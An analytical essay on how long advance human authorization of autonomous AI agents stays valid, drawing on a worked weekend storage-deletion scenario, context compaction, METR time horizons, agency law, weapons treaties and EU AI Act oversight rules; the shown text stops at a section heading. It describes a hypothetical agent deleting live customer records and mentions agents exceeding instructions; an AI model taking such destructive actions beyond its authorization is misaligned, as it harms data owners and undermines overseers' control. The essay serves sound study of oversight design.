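# How far in advance humans can meaningfully authorize an autonomous agent's actions

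## What it means to authorize an agent in advance

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, so that the text it produces can change files, send messages or run programs. A long-horizon agent pursues a goal over many steps, with little or no human input between them. The person who sets it to work therefore approves actions they have not seen, in circumstances that may change before the agent acts. People have long asked how far ahead they can authorize subordinates and representatives and still control what happens, and the question now arises routinely with agents that work through a night or a weekend.

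Suppose a company's cloud storage is nearly full. At six on Friday evening, the administrator tells an agent to free up space over the weekend by deleting the folders marked for deletion. The administrator has checked that they contain only old test data, and goes home. At eleven on Saturday morning, a colleague who is short of space elsewhere and doesn't know about the agent moves live customer records into one of the folders. At three on Sunday morning, the agent deletes that folder.

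The Friday instruction is an authorization, which is a person's advance decision that an agent may take certain actions. The lead time is the time between an authorization and an action taken under it, here 33 hours. Lead time can also be measured by the number of steps the agent takes in that interval, which might be six or six hundred.

A premise is a fact about the world or the task that the person relied on when giving the authorization. The administrator relied on the folder holding nothing that anyone needed, the backups working, and nobody else rearranging the storage. People seldom put such premises into words. When the colleague moved the records, one premise became false and the authorization for that folder lapsed. An authorization lapses when its premises no longer hold, whether or not anyone withdraws it. In this case nobody had withdrawn it, the agent's login still worked, and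 the wording of the instruction hadn't changed since Friday. The administrator didn't know about the move, and the colleague didn't know about the agent. Only the agent could have known about both, and only if it compared the folder's contents on Sunday with what had been there on Friday.

The damage happened because the colleague moved the records during the 33 hours, not because of the delay alone. If the colleague had moved them at five past six on Friday and the agent had deleted the folder at ten past, the authorization would have lapsed within a lead time of ten minutes. The agent could have deleted the folder a month later and still done what the administrator wanted, provided everyone had left it alone. A longer lead time gives the premises of an authorization more opportunity to fail, but how quickly they fail depends on who else is using the storage.

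### Four ways of approving

The administrator could have given permission for the clean-up in at least four ways, and the lead time differs with each.

With per-action approval, the agent asks before every deletion and waits for the answer. This cuts the lead time between approval and deletion to seconds, and the administrator can check the folder's current contents before agreeing. But somebody has to be awake to answer at three on Sunday morning, or the weekend's work stops at the first question.

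The administrator might instead approve a plan. On Friday evening the agent surveys the storage and lists forty folders to delete, and the administrator reads the list, approves it and leaves. The lead time now increases down the list, from a minute for the first folder to 33 hours for the one the colleague used. What the administrator has authorized depends on how the plan identifies what to delete. A plan that names the folder covers whatever it contains on Sunday, including the customer records, but a plan that lists individual files does not cover those records, because they were stored elsewhere when the agent wrote it.

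When the administrator gives the agent a goal and constraints, no particular deletion is approved. The instruction might be to cut the storage bill by a third before Monday without deleting anything that anyone has opened in the last ninety days. The ninety-day rule is a constraint, a limit on how the agent may pursue its goal. Lead time runs from Friday until the agent reaches the goal or the deadline, and some of Sunday's actions will be ones nobody thought of on Friday. Although this permission seems looser than the list of folders, it may be more reliable if the agent checks the ninety-day limit at the moment of deletion, because the limit then protects records in use wherever a colleague has put them. Checking only once, during Friday's survey, would leave anything that arrives later unprotected. A longer lead time therefore does not always mean a weaker authorization.

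A standing rule, such as an instruction to empty the marked folders every Sunday, has no upper limit on its lead time. The lead time is 33 hours on the first weekend and grows by a week each weekend after that. After a year, the agent may be acting on the decision of someone who has since left the company.

People can combine these forms, and they can shorten the lead time of most of them by adding checkpoints. At a checkpoint, the agent stops as planned until a person renews, changes or withdraws the authorization. A checkpoint at six on Saturday evening would have cut the lead time for the harmful deletion from 33 hours to nine. The administrator could also have found the customer records then, if they had opened the folder again instead of simply renewing the previous day's approval.

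Giving a subordinate a goal and limits instead of a list of actions is much older than software. Armies call this mission command, and it leaves the choice of means to the subordinate. When the plan no longer fits, the subordinate follows the commander's intent, a short statement whose parts are set by military doctrine. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, describes the practice as centralized planning with decentralized execution, and holds that subordinates should be able to carry out the intent when they are cut off from their commander. Nichols, a US Air Force cyber officer who runs a set of AI agents at home as a hobby, argues that commanders should treat agents as subordinates too, but notes that officers and agents differ in accountability. An officer who receives delegated authority becomes answerable for how they use it, and a commander can retrain, relieve or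 punish them. An agent has no career to lose, so that share of the responsibility falls back on the commander. Otherwise, the commander's problem is close to the administrator's, because a decision made on Friday's information has to govern an act on Sunday, when the person who made it is out of reach.

### How the agent carries the instruction

In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of research on agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) describe a loop that early systems established and later ones reuse. The model infers a next step, calls a tool, observes the result, and uses it to decide the following step. Engineers call the software around the model the harness. It assembles the text the model receives, offers it tools, carries out its calls, and determines when the run ends. Zhu and Cai treat the agent as a configured system of four parts: the model, the harness, the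 environment in which it acts, and the user or institution that delegates authority to it. A change to the harness can change what the agent does even when the model stays the same.

In the clean-up, the harness first sends the model the administrator's instruction and a description of the storage tools. The model produces a request to list the folders. The harness runs the request, adds the listing to the record and sends the whole record back, and the model produces the next request. The model retains nothing between steps, so its only information about the task, including the fact that an administrator set limits on Friday, is in the text it receives at each step.

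That text has a maximum length, the context window, and listings of a company's files fill it quickly. When the record comes near the maximum, many harnesses use context compaction, which replaces the record with a much shorter summary so that the agent can continue. The summary necessarily omits some details. Suppose the administrator had added on Friday that the agent should ask before touching any of the finance department's files. A summary written on Saturday night might keep the goal, the list of folders already deleted and the list still to do, but leave out the sentence about finance. The agent would then follow a broader instruction than the one the administrator gave. In a long run the harness may compact the record several times, making each new summary partly from an earlier one. A harness can guard against losing the original instruction by keeping it outside the summary and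 sending it again word for word at every step, though the agent may still misapply it.

Zhu and Cai argue that five things that can persist in an agent are not interchangeable: the context of a conversation, a memory of past episodes, a task record from which work can resume, a learned skill, and durable authority. Advance authorization runs into trouble when the authority outlasts the record of its terms. The agent keeps its login to the storage through every compaction, but it may lose the conditions on which the administrator granted it.

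Compaction is also a reason to measure lead time in both steps and elapsed time. Colleagues move files over hours and days, while the agent's working record fills up with each step it takes. An agent that takes six hundred steps in twenty minutes may lose a constraint before anything in the company has changed. If an agent pauses from Friday to Sunday after only three steps, it still has its instruction but may be acting on premises that stopped being true on Saturday.

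### What the time horizon measures

How large a task can people hand to an agent in one go? The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and its name invites confusion with the subject here. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed the 50% time horizon, which is the time humans typically take to complete the tasks that an AI model completes half the time. The current method appears in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For most tasks METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the work and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the agent's chance of success. If difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, an assumption that Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity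 of AI time horizons*, identifies and then relaxes, the curve is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a human needs, b is the steepness of the curve and h is the horizon. At t = h the predicted chance of success is one half.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's latest update, published on November 20. Citing the news outlet The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a human about a working week. The length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or increases about tenfold a year.

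The length of the time horizons is less certain than their trend. Human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates, and even for the previous set, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. However, a systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An estimated horizon of a forty-hour week could then be anywhere from about 17 to about 92 hours.

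None of these figures is the number of hours an agent runs. METR explicitly rejects that interpretation and adds that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. At five times human speed, an agent finishes a task that takes a human forty hours in eight. The weekend clean-up, by contrast, may keep an agent busy until Sunday without coming near the model's horizon. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and by the same reasoning, deleting forty folders is a few minutes' work done forty times. Usage records show how long agents run in practice.

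METR's time horizon does not measure how long an approval stays valid. Its tasks are self-contained and well specified, and most can be scored automatically. The test environment also doesn't change partway through a task, as it would if someone moved customer records into it. Zhu and Cai accept the horizon as evidence of capability, but warn that human completion time represents a task's complexity, not "the time an agent can safely remain unattended". The horizon is also shorter on ordinary work. Faisal reports a calculation by the author and investor Ramez Naam, based on internal data published by Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It put the horizon on real-world tasks, at an 80% success rate, at about nine minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives values 33 and 41 times higher, respectively.

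The judgment tasks that METR added in November give a further reason for caution. Models had to design new evaluations for METR's researchers, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the results useful. Noticing that Saturday's files do not belong in a folder marked for deletion is a much simpler judgment, and an agent may well manage it. It still depends on what somebody would want, though, and an agent that deleted the files would pass a test that only checks whether the folder is gone. But the growing time horizon makes it more tempting to approve a lot of work at once, because agents can finish more without help.

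### Three sources of failure

Three things can go wrong when a person approves an action in advance, and any of them can lead to the same folder being deleted. The world may change, as it did when the colleague moved the records. The agent may lose the instruction, as when compaction drops the sentence about finance, or misread it, as when the agent takes "marked for deletion" to include every folder with "old" in its name. Or the person may never have understood what they approved. Suppose one folder on Friday's list looks like old test data, but the payroll program reads a file from it every month. The administrator sees the name and approves a deletion they would have refused had they known about the file.

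One way to tell these apart is to imagine the deletion happening a minute after the approval. If it would have been right then but is wrong on Sunday, circumstances changed. If it would already have broken the instruction, the agent failed to retain the instruction or misread it. If it would have followed the instruction and still done harm, the authorization was mistaken from the start and did not lapse. Real cases mix these causes. If the agent failed to retain an instruction to ask about unfamiliar files, and asking might have revealed the colleague's change, then the records were lost because of both the change and the agent's failure.

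The remedies differ as well. Checking the folder again just before deletion can catch changes made since the approval, but it does little good if the agent has lost the constraint it should check against. Repeating the instruction word for word helps with compaction but doesn't detect Saturday's move. A shorter lead time doesn't help with the payroll folder, because the administrator would approve the same list again on Sunday.

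The evidence is stronger for some of these causes than for others. Mathematical models and military history are most useful for studying the changing world, because a modeller can set a rate of change and a historian can often date the event that made an order out of date. Experiments on AI agents are better suited to studying lost and misread instructions, because an experimenter can hold the environment still, lengthen the run and observe whether the agent keeps to its limits. Whether the person understood what they were authorizing is the hardest to study, because an agent's log can record when the administrator gave approval and the exact text on the screen, but not what the administrator took that text to mean.

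## What philosophy and law require of authority given in advance

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, which, once launched, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Many governments and campaigners wanted people to keep such control, but nobody had explained in detail what it consisted of. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) offered an explanation. It starts from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action when the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. The paper lets that process include machines and derives two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing. Time is not part of either condition, so applying them to the weekend clean-up helps show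 whether a long lead time matters in itself.

### Tracking and tracing

A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour changes with the relevant human reasons and with the facts those reasons depend on. One good result does not establish this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow a test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, based on what would have happened had the facts been different. Suppose a commander relies on a sensor to find out whether children are near a target. The sensor has to report children if and only if they are there. If their presence or absence would change the commander's reasons, the weapon's behaviour has to change too.

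One of their examples is an image classifier that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It classified new pictures correctly, but by responding to snow in the background, which most wolf pictures had and the husky pictures lacked. It would have classified a husky standing in snow as a wolf. An agent that deletes every folder marked for deletion has the same fault. On Friday evening nobody needs the marked folders, so the agent appears to follow the administrator's reasons. After the colleague's move on Saturday, the mark no longer matches those reasons. By Nozick's test the agent was already failing on Friday, because it would have deleted customer records then if a marked folder had contained any. The 33-hour delay only allowed an existing fault to do harm.

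An agent can meet the tracking condition on Sunday even if nobody is awake. Engineers can build in the responsiveness beforehand, for example by making the agent check when somebody last used each file. People can also change the agent's surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a car unable to deal safely with cyclists may stay under meaningful control if it has a separate lane. Similarly, the administrator could lock the folders on Friday so that nobody could add files before Monday. The premise that the folders held only old test data would then stay true all weekend, without the agent becoming any more perceptive.

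Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. This responsibility can come from an earlier act or omission. A drunk driver cannot drive carefully at the time of a crash, but is responsible for it because they chose to drink. Similarly, pilots should check before a flight whether the aircraft's collision-avoidance system will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot who skips the check and later cannot override the system may be responsible for an accident they could no longer prevent.

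People can therefore meet every requirement of tracing before the agent starts, though they may well fail to. For example, the agent's developers may know that context compaction can drop a constraint, but assume that customers will supervise the agent. The administrator may accept responsibility for the clean-up, but believe that the agent remembers everything it was told. Then nobody both understands the system and feels answerable for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap with weapons, where programmers know a machine's limits but leave the responsibility to commanders, who accept it but overestimate the machine.

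Mary Ellen O'Connell and Peter Asaro hold that a human operator must make a "near-time decision" to begin each attack with an autonomous weapon. Mark Roorda replies that no operator need take part at that point if commanders followed a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, before sending the weapon out. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that the controlling person need not be close to the effect in space or time, but they doubt that current procedures are enough, because commanders may not be able to judge what the weapon will do. They cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of six matters for a general to consider before deployment. The general can fully assess five of them in advance, such as the weapon's accuracy and the operators' training. The sixth is whether the general or their staff will be able to deactivate the weapon immediately if conditions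 require it, which only helps if someone is available to do so after deployment.

### Reasons near the action and far from it

An agent can respond to some of a person's reasons and miss others. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) ranks reasons by how closely they influence what a system does. A driver's intention to steer right is proximal, or close to the car's movement. The plan to go home is further away, or distal, and traffic laws and social norms are further still. Distal reasons are usually more complex, and they affect the car only through more proximal ones.

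The scale depends on time only in a relative sense. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe an operator on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars away from a crater. The signal takes about 14 minutes to arrive, but the vehicle still responds to the operator's most proximal reason, so they conclude that an absolute delay "will not affect the scale". This is true of the order of the reasons, but the example works because the crater does not move. If another vehicle were crossing the same ground, an instruction to steer left could be wrong by the time it arrived, and the scale would be the same. The scale helps to decide which reasons an agent should respond to, but not how long an instruction based on them will stay sound.

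Their main case is a fatal crash in 2016, in which a Tesla that was steering itself failed to recognize a lorry crossing the road. The car had responded properly to the driver's proximal reasons. It would have braked if he had braked, and it kept driving itself because he left the controls alone. But he also wanted to arrive safely, and the designers had not equipped the car to respond to that. It did not detect the lorry or recognize that the driver was in no position to intervene, so it did not slow down and stop in the emergency lane. In the weekend clean-up, the agent follows the proximal instruction to delete the marked folders but misses the distal one, which is to free up space without losing anything the company needs.

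Proximal instructions also tend to go out of date sooner. A list of folders may be wrong once a colleague moves some files, while the wish to keep customer records will probably last as long as the company. This is a reason to give an agent the purpose as well as the list when the lead time is long. But designing a system to respond to distal reasons is far more complex, as Mecacci and Santoni de Sio acknowledge for cars. The agent has to work out what the purpose implies for a folder that nobody mentioned.

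Whether an agent is under control also depends on what counts as a reason. At three on Sunday morning the administrator still believes that the folder holds old test data. If the agent only has to follow what the administrator has in mind, the deletion is under control. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* defends a stricter view, in which the system must track normative reasons, the considerations that actually count for or against an action. On that view the customer records count against the deletion even though the administrator has never heard of them. The stricter view fits better with the idea of a lapsed authorization, because a premise can fail without the person who relied on it finding out. It also requires the agent to discover facts that the person in charge does not know.

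### What an overseer needs at the time

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, write about the person who supervises a system. They assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and hold that a supervisor is effective only if four conditions are met:

- Causal power: the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
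- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including what could go wrong and what would prevent it.
- Self-control: the person can decide on a course of action and carry it out.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to do the job properly.

The first three together make the person morally responsible, and an effective overseer also has fitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues define knowledge and self-control relative to the overseer's "decision situation", and their diagram shows someone facing a choice now.

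At three on Sunday morning, the administrator has little of this. They could log in from home and stop the agent, so they have causal power in a limited sense, and their intentions are still good. But they are asleep, so they cannot decide or act, and they do not know there is anything to stop. A stop button alone would help very little, but an alert that woke them and named the folder would supply most of what is missing.

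Reversible actions give people more time to correct mistakes. Sterz and colleagues count the reversal of faulty decisions as a form of oversight. If the storage system keeps deleted files for thirty days, the administrator still has causal power on Monday and can use it once somebody notices that the records are gone. The fact that the approval was 33 hours old then matters less than whether anyone will discover the mistake within the thirty days.

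One can instead apply the four conditions to Friday evening, when the administrator was awake and well intentioned, and could have changed the instruction or withheld it. Only their knowledge is in doubt. Sterz and colleagues require only enough knowledge for the purpose, but for a decision that takes effect on Sunday, knowing what the folders contain on Friday is not enough. The administrator would also need to know how often colleagues use those folders, and whether the agent would notice if someone used them. An administrator who knew that nobody had touched the folders in three years could reasonably approve a month of deletions, but if twenty people used them every day, an hour might be too long.

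The two ways of applying the conditions serve different purposes. Friday's decision may be enough to make the administrator answerable for the loss, but preventing the loss requires an agent that notices the change or a person who can be reached. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would object to using tracing only to establish who is answerable. They want people along the chain to be able and motivated to prevent bad outcomes, and they suspect that relying on computers weakens people's sense of responsibility.

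*Don't blame me* (2026) has some experimental evidence on that last point. In a study of people overseeing a drone that crashed, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. The study compared people by choice, not lead time, and measured what they felt. Still, it suggests a weakness in checkpoints, since an administrator who can only press "continue" on Saturday evening may renew the authorization on paper but feel less responsible for what follows.

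Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, describe the same shift in military command. They argue that as systems become more autonomous, human authority moves upstream into design and policy, and commanders lose the chance to deliberate at the point of action. They accept upstream authority as one form of meaningful involvement, but they also want mandatory human checkpoints when a situation crosses a defined threshold of escalation. The essay offers no data of its own, but its proposal is useful here because a checkpoint triggered by events can catch a change on Saturday morning, seven hours before a checkpoint scheduled for that evening would.

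### The case for deciding in advance

People constantly act on decisions they made earlier. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman treats an intention about the future as part of a larger plan. For example, someone who decides in March to visit a friend in June buys a ticket and turns down other invitations for that week. The plan is partial because it need not settle what the two will do when they meet. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, who build their scale partly on Bratman's work, quote the view that such intentions "resist (to some extent) revision and reconsideration". Such intentions also push a person's later choices towards consistency with the plan.

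The argument for this resistance starts from human limits. Deliberation takes time, which people often lack when they have to act. People also have to coordinate with others and with their own later selves, so they need to rely on decisions already made. A traveller who reconsidered the June visit every morning would save no time and give nobody a settled plan to rely on. It is therefore rational to settle some matters early and leave them settled unless something important comes up. Researchers have since used simulations to study how often an agent should reconsider. Rules serve a similar purpose, as Joseph Raz had suggested in 1975, because they too coordinate and structure what people do later. A legislature can control traffic without approving each driver's stop at a red light.

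The administrator can use all of this to defend the Friday instruction, but in Bratman's cases the planner is usually present when the time comes to act. If the friend falls ill in May, the traveller hears about it and changes the plan. Resistance to reconsideration is safe because it is limited and because the person who would reconsider also receives the news. When someone delegates the action, the agent may receive the news while only the administrator knows the reasons for the plan. Advance authority can work as a plan does only if the administrator also delegates some of the reconsidering, by telling the agent which events should make it stop or ask.

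An older objection is that nobody can consent to what they could not foresee. The administrator agreed to the deletion of marked folders and would have been horrified to learn that this included customer records. On this view, consent covers only what the person had in mind, so it covers less of what happens the earlier it is given.

One reply is that people can consent to a type of action without knowing each instance. American agency law allows this even where it is especially wary of consent. A legal agent, meaning a person who acts for somebody else, owes that person loyalty and may do something otherwise disloyal only with their consent. Under section 8.06 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), the consent may cover a single act, or a stated kind of act that both sides could expect to come up in the agent's normal work. The agent must also have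 disclosed the material facts, unless the other person has indicated that they already know them or don't wish to. So advance consent is possible without complete knowledge, but it can't be unlimited. By analogy, the administrator consented to the deletion of old test files they had never opened, because anyone would expect to find such files in those folders, but did not consent to the deletion of customer records, which nobody would expect to find there.

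A second reply holds that a person who chooses a procedure must accept its results. In Fischer and Ravizza's theory, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present it, someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin. This shows that the person is accountable for the outcome, but not that they authorized it. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, make a similar argument about legal liability. They argue that liability depends on whether a kind of harm was foreseeable, not on whether anyone could have predicted exactly how it would happen. Published incidents in which agents exceeded their instructions have made that kind of harm foreseeable, so an agent's unpredictability is part of the risk that its deployer takes on. Blycha and colleagues are also promoting a system for registering AI agents and attaching legal terms to them, but this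 argument does not depend on it.

The objection is right that the administrator never authorized the loss of the customer records, but this does not mean that they authorized nothing or can disown the result. An advance authorization should therefore describe the kinds of action it covers narrowly enough that the person giving it has some idea of what each kind includes, and the agent should treat anything else as unauthorized.

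### Agency law and changed circumstances

Courts have long had to decide what a representative (the agent) may do when the person they represent (the principal) is out of reach. The Restatement summarizes American case law, and its rules have no legal force until a court adopts them. Section 2.01 ties the agent's authority to the moment of action. An agent has actual authority when, "at the time of taking action", the agent reasonably believes that the principal wants the agent to take it, and that belief accords with what the principal has communicated (the principal's "manifestations").

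Section 2.02, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Agency*, defines the scope of the authority. It covers what the principal stated or implied, and whatever is necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives. The scope depends on what the agent reasonably understands "when the agent determines how to act". If the principal's meaning is unclear, the agent must read the instruction as a reasonable person in the agent's position would, given the circumstances the agent has notice of. In the casebook's example, a driver sent across the country with a package may buy petrol but not a games console.

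Under Section 3.09, authority ends when circumstances arise from which "the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal no longer would assent", even if nobody revokes it. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Implied Termination* (2016) gives the example of an agent told to buy silver just before the price doubles overnight. The agent may reasonably infer that the instruction has ended or is at least suspended.

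Suppose the administrator had given the weekend's work to a human clerk. If the clerk opened the folder on Sunday and saw customer records, the clerk would no longer have authority to delete it, despite Friday's instruction. If the clerk had no sign that anything had changed, the authority would continue. The test is what the clerk should reasonably have concluded, so a clerk who saw that the folder had grown to ten times its Friday size, and deleted it without looking inside, could not use their failure to draw a conclusion as a defense.

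Legal authority can therefore continue after an authorization has lapsed. A premise can fail without anyone knowing, but under section 3.09 legal authority ends only when the agent has grounds to see that the principal would no longer agree. The American Law Institute applies a similar rule to a principal's death and to revocation, which end the agent's authority only once the agent has notice of them. These rules protect an agent who acts in good faith on old information, but they don't protect the customer records. A company that wants to prevent such losses has to make sure that news of a change reaches the agent.

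None of these sections sets a maximum lead time. The parties may agree on an end date, but otherwise the authority continues until an event ends it. Under section 3.08, a written instrument can keep an agent's authority in force after the principal loses mental capacity. For example, an elderly man may give his daughter power over his bank accounts before he develops dementia, then live for ten more years without being able to review anything she does. The law allows this because it requires her to act loyally for his benefit, stay within the scope of her authority, and follow his lawful instructions while he can still give them.

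### Why an AI agent is not a legal agent

Somebody must bear those duties. Under section 1.01, agency requires one person to assent to another person acting on their behalf and subject to their control, and the other person to consent. Under section 3.05, any person may serve as an agent. That includes companies, which the law treats as persons, but not software. Kleinberger (2011), in a textbook on agency law, writes that a machine or computer program "cannot be an agent, even when serving an intermediary function".

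Section 3.09 therefore does not bind the agent that cleans up the storage. A developer can still instruct it to apply the same test and stop when the evidence suggests that the administrator would no longer agree. That may be a good instruction, but the agent has no legal duty to follow it, and if it fails, people remain responsible. Blycha and colleagues cite Moffatt v Air Canada, a 2024 Canadian decision in which the tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In Mobley v Workday, also in 2024, a federal court in California allowed a claim to proceed that the vendor of an AI screening tool, not the tool itself, had acted as an employer's agent.

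The legal standard would also be hard to apply to a language model. The law compares a clerk with a reasonable person in the clerk's position, and judges know roughly what such a person notices and remembers. They have no comparable knowledge of a model whose record of the task has been summarized three times. If the sentence about finance was lost on Saturday night, it is unclear whether judges should consider what the agent ought to have concluded from the whole record or only from the text it still had.

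A working login does not establish that an agent has legal authority. Blycha and colleagues distinguish technical authorization, which shows that a system let an agent in, from legal authority, which depends on who granted the power and whether they validly did so. People can also appear to have authority that they lack. Under section 3.11, the end of an agent's actual authority does not by itself end the agent's apparent authority, so outsiders may go on dealing with a dismissed representative for as long as they reasonably believe that nothing has changed. A storage system has no beliefs to correct, so it will accept the agent's login until someone cancels it or it expires.

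### Time limits on weapons

The law of weapons is unusual in setting numerical limits on how long a device may stay dangerous after people lose control of it. Hague Convention VIII of 1907 forbids states to lay unanchored contact mines unless the mines become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. The convention sets no number of hours for anchored mines, which must become harmless as soon as they break loose from their moorings.

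Both rules address the same danger. A contact mine cannot distinguish a warship from a fishing boat, so its only safeguard is its position, which an unanchored mine begins to lose at once. The one-hour limit keeps the lead time short because the mine is expected to drift out of position soon. A mooring holds an anchored mine in place, and a mechanism can detect when the mooring breaks. A rule tied to that break protects shipping whether the cable lasts a day or a year.

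Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states adopted in 1996, sets longer limits for anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. No more than 10% of the activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each must also have a back-up that deactivates it, so that after 120 days no more than one in a thousand still works as a mine. Out of 10,000 activated mines, up to 1,000 could remain undestroyed after a month, and up to 10 could still work after four months. The drafters thus regulated reliability as well as duration, on the assumption that some of the mechanisms would fail. For mines laid by other means, the protocol allows a state to do without the mechanisms if it marks and fences the area and has soldiers monitor it. People on the spot can take the place of a time limit. (Many states have since given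 up anti-personnel mines altogether under the Ottawa treaty of 1997.)

These figures do not transfer to AI agents, because they apply to devices that cannot detect that a war has ended or that villagers have returned to their fields, and because they reflect what states were willing to accept as much as any measurement of how fast battlefields change. The choice between a time limit and a condition does transfer, as does the requirement that whichever mechanism ends the authority work nearly every time.

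Policy on autonomous weapons has so far relied more on descriptions of limits than on numbers. The January 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires such weapons to complete an engagement within a timeframe and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do so must break off or get further operator input before continuing. In its 2021 position, the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended limits on the duration, area and scale of use, so that people could exercise judgment over a specific attack. Both documents address time and area together, which makes sense if the worry is that conditions might have changed since the weapon was authorized. Civilians are far less likely to wander into an attack during an hour over open sea than during an hour over a town. Neither document gives a figure, so commanders must decide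 how long a weapon may operate.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 is the main rule on human oversight in the European Union's AI Act. The current version, consolidated in July 2026 and reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use". This oversight is meant to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

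The article lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. They should be able to understand its capacities and limitations, monitor its operation, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of the human tendency to rely on it too much. They should also be able to decide in any particular situation to disregard or reverse the output, and to intervene or halt the system in a safe state. Sterz and colleagues, who examined the nearly final text in 2024, found that the list reflects their conditions of knowledge, causal power and self-control, but includes little that directly matches their condition of fitting intentions. They also criticized the list as a loose collection that is very specific about a stop button but vague about what an overseer must understand.

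The article requires that people be able to oversee the system throughout its use, so a provider cannot comply by reviewing it carefully before launch and leaving no means of intervening afterwards. But it sets no maximum interval between a person's approval and the system's action, and does not require anyone to approve each action or check the system at fixed times. The one exception is for certain systems that identify people remotely by their biometric features. At least two competent people must separately verify and confirm an identification before the deployer acts on it. This rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where the double check is disproportionate under EU or national law.

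Article 14 is less clear about whether an overseer may be asleep. It obliges the provider to supply a system that people can monitor and stop, and a provider might argue that a working stop button satisfies this at any hour. The word "effectively" suggests otherwise, since a stop button doesn't reduce risk when nobody is in a position to press it. The proportionality clause allows different answers for different systems. An overnight run might not need anyone awake if somebody checks the results before they take effect, but a system that acts on people's benefits or medical care as it runs probably needs someone awake throughout.

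A storage clean-up would usually fall outside these rules, because they cover only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The rules also do not apply yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, they take effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for the systems under Annex I. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a lack of clear standards for when oversight is effective and expects compliance testing to be complex. Sterz and colleagues expect European standards bodies to fill in some of the detail and courts to decide disputed cases. Either could eventually set an interval for a given kind of system, but they would need a way to estimate how quickly the facts behind an approval go out of date.

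## Mathematical models and simulations of how long an authorization stays valid

Reliability engineers have a standard way to estimate how long a component will last if it can fail at any moment, and the same mathematics applies to the premises of an authorization. Suppose premises fail at a constant rate of r per hour, so that each hour removes the same share of whatever chance of survival remains. The chance that all of them still hold after T hours is

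P(T) = exp(-rT)

If r is 0.02 per hour, something the administrator relied on fails once every 50 hours on average. The chance that everything still holds is 85% 8 hours after the approval, 62% after 24 hours, and 52% after 33 hours, when the agent reaches the folder with the customer records. An administrator who wants to be 95% sure can rely on the approval for about 2.6 hours, and one who wants to be 99% sure can rely on it for about half an hour. This value of r is illustrative, as are the other inputs to the worked examples below. A real administrator would have to estimate r, perhaps from the storage system's log of past changes.

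When premises fail independently, the chance that they all hold is the product of their separate chances. If each premise fails at a constant rate, the rates add. Suppose colleagues change each of the forty folders on Friday's list about once every 2,000 hours, or twelve weeks. The rate is 0.0005 per hour for one folder and 0.02 for the whole list, so an approval that depends on forty fairly safe assumptions lasts only fifty hours on average. But any particular folder has a more than 98% chance of being unchanged after 33 hours. If the agent can skip changed folders, one failed premise need not invalidate the approval for the rest of the weekend's work.

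The rate of change is seldom constant in practice. Colleagues might change the storage at a rate of 0.05 per hour during the working day and 0.002 at night, which would give an approval a 67% chance of staying valid for eight hours by day and a 98% chance overnight. When the rate varies, the sum of the hourly rates replaces rT. Some changes also have a known date. If the finance department will start using a folder at midnight on Saturday, one check just after midnight is more useful than any number of checks before it.

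### How often to check

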